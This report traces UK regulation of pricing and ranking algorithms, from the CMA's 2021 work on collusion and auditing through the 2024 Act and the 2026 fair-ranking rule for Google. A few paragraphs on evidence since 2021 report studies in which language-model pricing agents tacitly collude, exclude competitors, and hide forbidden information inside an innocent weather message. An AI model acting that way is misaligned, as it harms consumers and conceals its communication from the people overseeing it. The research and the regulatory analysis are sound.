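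In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Journal of Political Economy, 2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came at around the time the software arrived. Stations that buy software may also differ from those that do not, for example because they are better managed, so the economists used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

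The CMA, citing a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, reported that margins rose by around 9 per cent after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competition. A margin is the gap between price and cost, and a 9 per cent rise would take a margin of 10 cents a litre to 10.9 cents. The rise began about a year after the software had spread through the market. In places with just two stations, the paper found that margins did not change if only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did.

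Better demand prediction alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations with no competitors. The pattern looks like weaker competition, and the delay led the CMA to suggest that the algorithms had learned to collude tacitly. They may have, but two stations that bought software from the same supplier could produce a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), who also worked on the study, raise the possibility of collusion among firms that adopt the same software. The OECD also treated the German research as evidence about shared suppliers. The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and any misclassified stations would make the comparison less reliable.

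### Evidence since 2021

The warning about shared suppliers has gained the most practical support. In 2023 the OECD said that the biggest risk of collusion by algorithm seemed to come from several firms using the same supplier's pricing software, while economists still disagreed about how dangerous self-learning programs were. The OECD cited the German research and American cases about software that recommended room rates to hotels and rents to landlords.

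By 2026 the CMA had a case of this kind, an investigation into hotels that included the data company CoStar. The law firm TLT connected CoStar's platform with the CMA's concerns about shared suppliers. TLT thought the CMA was likely to object if a tool gave a business tailored price recommendations based partly on information from other businesses using it. The investigation shows that the CMA now considers the problem serious enough to pursue, though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing under way. Concern about shared suppliers predates such software. In 2003 the Office of Fair Trading penalised companies after finding that Umbro, which supplied football shirts, had helped retailers collude on prices.

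Shared software also has defenders. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that pricing algorithms make rents respond faster to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. In some economic models, better forecasts can also undermine a cartel, because a member who knows demand is about to be high has more to gain by undercutting the others then. The concern about competitors' private data remains despite both arguments, since a landlord could react quickly to a downturn using public information and its own vacancies.

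The law on competitors sharing an algorithm supplier is clearer than it was. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), an article for businesses, warns that competitors can break UK law by exchanging sensitive information indirectly through the supplier. If their programs only react to each other, the CMA still needs evidence of an agreement or concerted practice to use the ban on anti-competitive agreements. But it may be able to order changes after a market investigation without proving that the firms had any understanding.

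Research on self-learning programs has moved from Q-learning to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A firm can give a pricing agent built on one of these models a goal in ordinary words, without writing a pricing rule. The CMA cites simulations by Fish and colleagues (2025) in which such agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and the results depended on how the researchers worded their instructions. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that the risk fell when there were more agents and when they differed more from each other. This is somewhat reassuring for markets with many sellers, but less so if most of them buy the same model.

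In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues (2024) told AI agents not to share sensitive information directly, and the agents learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. If pricing agents did this, their owners could exchange information without knowing it.

This makes the CMA's 2021 warning about autonomous collusion more plausible, since a business can now set up a capable pricing agent cheaply without training one from scratch. But most of the evidence still comes from simulations. In 2026 the CMA named two studies of real markets, the German one and Musolff's (2025) study of online retail, and said researchers had reached "no overall consensus". It had nevertheless made deterring algorithmic price collusion a priority in its draft plan for 2026–27, according to Mohan (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths. The CMA also cites an experiment by Nikandrova and Parekh (2025)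 in which agents built on language models learned to exclude competitors. This gives some support to the paper's concern about exclusion, but the Google Shopping case is much stronger evidence because it involved a real company and real customers.

The case for worrying about personalised list prices has changed less. In 2023 the OECD reviewed surveys of firms, most of them small, and found frequent use of software that follows competitors' prices or adjusts to demand, but not much personalised pricing. It added that personalised pricing was becoming more feasible because firms were collecting more data on their customers. In its 2026 article, the CMA gave no new estimate of how common the practice was. It listed personalised offers among the possible benefits of pricing algorithms, since they can make products affordable to more people, and told businesses to be open about using them.

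## Explaining and auditing algorithms, 2020 to 2026

A business must understand its pricing algorithm to be open about it. In *Digital Markets*, a speech to a Fordham competition law conference in October 2020, Coscelli said it was "not acceptable" for firms to be unable to explain the outputs of their algorithms. He said the CMA would study how requirements for explanations and audits might work in practice, but he did not say how much detail he wanted. For example, a hotel-booking site might only have to list the factors it uses to rank hotels, or it might have to explain why a particular customer saw one hotel above another, which is much harder.

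He spent far more of the speech on ex ante regulation. In 2016 he had warned that detailed rules could lock a market into its existing shape, but now he said "the case for regulation is clearly made". He relied on the CMA's advertising study, which had found that competitors could no longer challenge Google and Facebook on equal terms. Google charged advertisers 30 to 40 per cent more than Bing for the same search terms. The price gap alone is weak evidence, since a click from Google may be worth more to an advertiser. Coscelli also pointed to network effects and to the firms' ability to extend their power into neighbouring markets. He wanted a Digital Markets Unit to enforce a code of conduct with fines, and he thought structural changes to some firms might follow if regulation failed.

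The rules Coscelli now wanted would follow a year-long study of the market and apply only to a few firms with strategic market status, so the change was narrower than it sounds.

### Uncertainty and the cost of waiting

In his Bannerman lecture of February 2021, Coscelli answered the argument that competition authorities should hold back when they are unsure. Supporters of this view say that too much enforcement has a "chilling" effect on investment and innovation. Some go further and, following the American judge Frank Easterbrook, argue that failing to intervene is the less harmful mistake, because the market will eventually correct it.

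Coscelli accepted that intervention could deter investment, but said authorities had to weigh this against the harm from doing nothing. He argued that digital markets can tip quickly towards monopoly, that competition is then unlikely to recover by itself, and that enforcement after the event often comes too late. Authorities could learn more by studying the markets, as the CMA had just done with algorithms, but some uncertainty would always remain.

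Suppose a merger has a 30 per cent chance of costing consumers £100 million and a 70 per cent chance of benefiting them by £20 million. An authority that has to show harm is more likely than not must allow it, although the expected loss is £30 million and the expected gain only £14 million. Coscelli wanted a lower standard of proof for mergers by the most powerful platforms, which would let the CMA block a deal like this. But if blocking it also deterred investment in start-ups worth £30 million to consumers, the CMA would do better to allow it. The case for a lower standard therefore depends on how much intervention deters investment, which Coscelli did not estimate.

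His best-known statistic was that the five largest digital firms made 400 acquisitions between 2008 and 2018 and no authority blocked any of them. This makes it hard to believe authorities were too strict, but it doesn't show how many of the deals did harm.

The argument fits mergers better than algorithms. A regulator can revise a rule about search rankings far more easily than it can separate two merged companies, so acting too early on an algorithm is a less serious mistake. Waiting may also do less harm, except to a business that closes because it has lost its place in the rankings.

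### What investigators can learn from outside

The CMA's January 2021 paper described how to investigate an algorithmic system with and without the firm's help. The simplest method that doesn't need the firm's help is to use mystery shoppers, real people who use a website and record what they see. They have the browsing and purchase histories that the CMA's own tests in 2017 had largely removed. But they also differ from each other in many ways, so if two of them see different prices, it can be hard to tell which difference was responsible.

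Scraping collects far more data. Hannák and colleagues (2017) used it on two freelance marketplaces to compare workers' ratings and search positions with their perceived gender and race. A study like this can show that one group ranks lower, but it is harder to tell whether the cause is the ranking software itself or biased customer reviews that feed into it. Scraping may also be impractical on some sites and can raise legal and ethical problems.

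Simulated users give investigators more control because investigators build each browsing history themselves and can change one characteristic while leaving the rest alone. AdFisher, a research tool, creates these histories for simulated people of different ages and genders and compares the advertisements they receive. But the CMA warned that an algorithm may treat real customers differently because their histories are richer.

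Chen and colleagues (2015) used a more technical method to audit Uber's surge prices. They imitated the app, sent requests containing data they had chosen to Uber's system, and recorded the complete response. An investigator can use this technique to see how changing anything in the request affects the price, but not what other information the company adds on its own computers.

Uber later told the CMA that it did not set prices using information about individual riders or their devices, such as payment method or a low battery. An outsider could check part of this by requesting the same journey at the same moment from accounts that differed only in payment method. Identical prices would support Uber's statement for those accounts, but would not rule out personalisation based on a travel history that the test accounts lacked.

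Collusion is even harder to investigate from outside. An investigator may be able to tell from prices across a market that competition has weakened, but not what each firm's program contributed.

### What access adds

The CMA recommended that investigators with access to a firm's internal information start with its documents. These can show what the firm wanted the system to achieve, which measure it trained the system to maximise, and what its own reviews found. However, the system may not behave as its designers intended.

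Records of the system's inputs and outputs are better evidence of its behaviour. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission analysed 1.7 billion search queries. A price-comparison service near the bottom of the results may get few clicks because of its position or because people don't want it. To separate these explanations, the Commission simulated swapping the positions of results and checked whether the number of clicks changed. This kind of analysis can show how much traffic a competitor loses from a lower position, but finding out why Google put it there requires the documents and the code.

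Investigators can also read the code. In the Australian competition authority's case against the hotel-comparison site Trivago, experts examined the code together with the input and output data. According to *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a paper by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, the authority found that Trivago's ranking favoured hotels that paid it higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Reading the code can work well for a narrow question like whether commission affects the ranking, but it is much less useful for complex machine learning, because even the developers may not fully understand how the system produces its outputs. The CMA also pointed out that malicious software survives in open-source programs whose code anyone can read.

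Running the code is usually more powerful. An auditor could enter the same hotel twice with different commissions and see whether its position changed. The result is reliable for the cases tested, but an auditor can't test every case.

The CMA thought a randomised trial might be the most effective audit for many systems. A booking site could, for example, show half its visitors a ranking that ignored commission and compare what the two groups paid. Large websites already run many such trials for their own purposes, so another need not cost much. An auditor may also be able to reuse an old one. A trial measures the effect on real customers without anyone needing to understand the code. A trial on a single site would reveal less about collusion, which depends on how other firms' programs respond.

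### Remedies and their limits

The CMA said that if it found a problem, it might order a firm to tell consumers more about its system, or to let approved researchers and auditors see data and documents and interview developers. It could demand regular compliance reports or a continuous feed of data. It might require a firm to publish a risk assessment before changing an algorithm and an evaluation afterwards. The strongest remedy was an order to change the algorithm, with a monitoring trustee to check that the firm had done so.

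The CMA reached a similar conclusion to Coscelli's, that firms "must ensure that they are able to explain how their algorithmic systems work". A simple decision tree is easy to explain. For a complex system, a firm can build a simpler "proxy" model that gives roughly the same results and explain that instead, though the explanation will be wrong wherever the two models differ. The CMA did not want firms to publish everything, because detailed explanations could help websites manipulate their rankings, and competitors who understood each other's pricing software might find it easier to collude.

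It also admitted that audits go out of date. Firms often update their systems, so a ranking that passes in January may be unfair by March. The CMA therefore wanted continuing monitoring. A system may also behave differently in a sandbox, a controlled test environment that a regulator supervises, than in real use, especially if it learns over time or reacts to other firms' algorithms. For instance, testing a pricing program alone would not show whether it colludes with competitors' programs.

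### The 2021 consultation

The CMA received 35 responses to the paper, including submissions from Google, Facebook, Uber, Which? and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and summarised them in May 2021. Most respondents thought the CMA had chosen the right harms. In its summary, the CMA rarely identified who had made an argument, and it reported the objections without answering them.

Several respondents worried about the cost of supplying information and the risk to trade secrets. Others suggested that the CMA could limit both by reading a firm's business documents first and asking for data and code only if it still needed them. Some wanted much more disclosure, such as a national register of algorithms for firms above a certain size, or checks before a firm put a system into use, similar to planning permission.

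Some respondents wanted explanations detailed enough to educate people, but not so detailed that firms would have to revise them continually. Others thought developers should have to make automated systems transparent and explainable, and should be accountable for their choices.

The more technical objections were harder to deal with. Some respondents said the CMA had wrongly assumed that firms always keep their training data and end up with one finished algorithm. They considered mystery shopping too superficial for fast-changing businesses, and direct connections to a firm's data too detailed. A firm could also manipulate the data it sends through such a connection. The suggested answer was to collect data independently as well, and several respondents cited Citizen Browser, a project in which the news organisation The Markup paid a panel of people to share data from their social media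 accounts.

Several respondents thought existing law could deal with many of the harms, but some doubted that it could handle programs that learn to collude without any communication between people. Responsibility could be unclear even in a simple case. If a small shop asks a social media platform to target a discount and the platform's algorithm discriminates, the shop or the platform might be liable.

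### Who audits the auditors?

The CMA took these questions to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which also includes the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. The DRCF divided audits into three types. A governance audit checks a firm's policies and procedures, an empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs, and a technical audit examines the system's data, code and methods. Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments included the first two types. A trustee would check how Google made and recorded its design decisions, and other companies would test the new tools.

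The DRCF's main worry was the lack of standards. Outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could sell algorithm audits, and auditors had no agreed test to apply. The DRCF argued that without common standards, an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Academics and charities often could not access systems and risked legal action if they scraped data. Even when an audit found harm, the people affected might have no way to get redress.

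Regulators could approve private auditors and let them certify systems. This would cover many more firms than regulators could inspect themselves, but regulators would lose some control over how the audits were done. The DRCF thought private audits might work better alongside regulators' own checks than in place of them. It was also more pessimistic than the CMA had been about how long an audit result would stay valid, because firms retrain some models every day and others change separately on each user's device. The paper was for discussion and committed none of the four regulators to a policy.

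### The powers in the 2024 Act

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA much of the access it had wanted. The main provision is section 69, *Power to require information*, which came into force on 1 January 2025. Its wording covers most of the audit methods from 2021, although it does not mention algorithms.

The CMA begins by sending an "information notice", which must state what information it wants, when, where and in what form, and what may happen if the recipient does not comply. It can send one to anyone, whether or not it has designated them as having strategic market status, and can demand information held abroad. The information must be relevant to the CMA's digital markets functions.

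The CMA can also make the recipient of a notice produce information that does not yet exist. It can require a firm to "perform a specified demonstration or test", or to change how it normally treats some or all of its users. Together, these powers appear to let the CMA order a randomised trial. The CMA can also make a firm collect or keep information that it would otherwise not have. This partly answers the objection that training data may have disappeared, but it does not help with data deleted before the notice.

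Other sections of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* cover access, interviews, entry to business premises and reports by "skilled persons". The CMA cannot use section 69 for ordinary cartel investigations, even those about pricing algorithms. For those cases it must rely on its competition-law powers, which already let it demand data and code.

### The rules for Google's rankings

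On 17 June 2026, eight months after giving Google strategic market status in search, the CMA imposed a fair ranking rule on the company in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. The rule covers unpaid search results, including those in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must use objective criteria and apply them equally to its own services and equivalent services from other companies. It may not consider whether a website advertises with Google or has refused to let Google use its content in generative AI. New search features can be exempt from the equal-treatment requirement for up to six months while Google works out where to place them.

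Google must also explain how it ranks results. It must give websites at least 30 business days' notice of important changes if they can do something to protect their position, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days that a change has harmed a UK market, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

Because of the words "can explain", Google does not have to give websites notice of a large change that it cannot explain and that they can do nothing about. Coscelli had called that kind of ignorance unacceptable in 2020. Such changes may be rare in practice, because the standard of explanation is low. In its decision on the rule, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA said Google need only be able to explain what is changing and why. It thought the introduction of BERT, a language model that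 Google uses to interpret searches, would probably have met that standard. Google does not have to tell a particular website why it fell from third place to tenth, and it can withhold information that would help people manipulate the results.

The CMA had originally proposed that an independent auditor check Google's starting position. Guardian Media Group, Skyscanner and Trainline were among those in favour. Google called an outside audit unnecessary and inefficient, and offered to lead an audit itself under the CMA's supervision. Instead, the CMA decided "in the first instance" to ask Google for an implementation plan and information about its internal policies, how it would monitor them and who would oversee them. Google must report every six months in the first year, and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied.

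In the DRCF's terms, this is closest to a governance audit. The CMA will learn what Google's policies are and how Google says it enforces them, which is weaker evidence than a test of the rankings. If it has concerns, it can demand such a test or commission a skilled person's report. But an unfair ranking may be hard to spot from Google's own reports, and an independent check at the start would have given the CMA a baseline for later results.

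Google also argued that the CMA had underestimated the rule's costs and lacked evidence for its benefits. The CMA replied that an increase of less than 0.01 per cent in the value of Google's general search would be enough to cover the costs. That threshold is tiny because search is so valuable, and it doesn't show that the rule will achieve such an increase. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) gives Google until 17 December 2026 to comply, so there were no results to judge at the start of that month.

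The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to explain how it uses publishers' search content in generative AI and to let publishers control that use. A data portability rule for Google search, which the CMA introduced with the fair ranking rule, makes Google's voluntary tool for transferring users' data a legal obligation. That rule requires much less than the bulk sharing of click-and-query data that Coscelli had proposed at Fordham.

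The CMA accepted commitments from Apple and Google on how their app stores review and rank apps. These took effect on 1 April 2026. Hayter (2026), the official in charge of the new regime, said in his September speech *On track* that the CMA expected the first compliance data by the end of that month. He conceded that commitments were "only as good as the monitoring and enforcement of them".

### Coscelli after the CMA

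Coscelli left the CMA before any of these powers existed and became head of European business at the consultancy Keystone Strategy. He later joined a panel on AI and competition policy at a Keystone event in London with Jonathan Kanter and Doha Mekki, who had both led antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice. Keystone's *Live from London* reports that the speakers expected several companies around the world to shape AI, because no single product could meet every need and rival countries would support their own systems. They still saw a risk of monopoly and wanted authorities to act early enough to keep markets open.

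The call for early action resembles Coscelli's argument in the Bannerman lecture. But Keystone attributes these views to the speakers as a group, and its account does not cover whether firms should have to explain their algorithms or submit them to audits.
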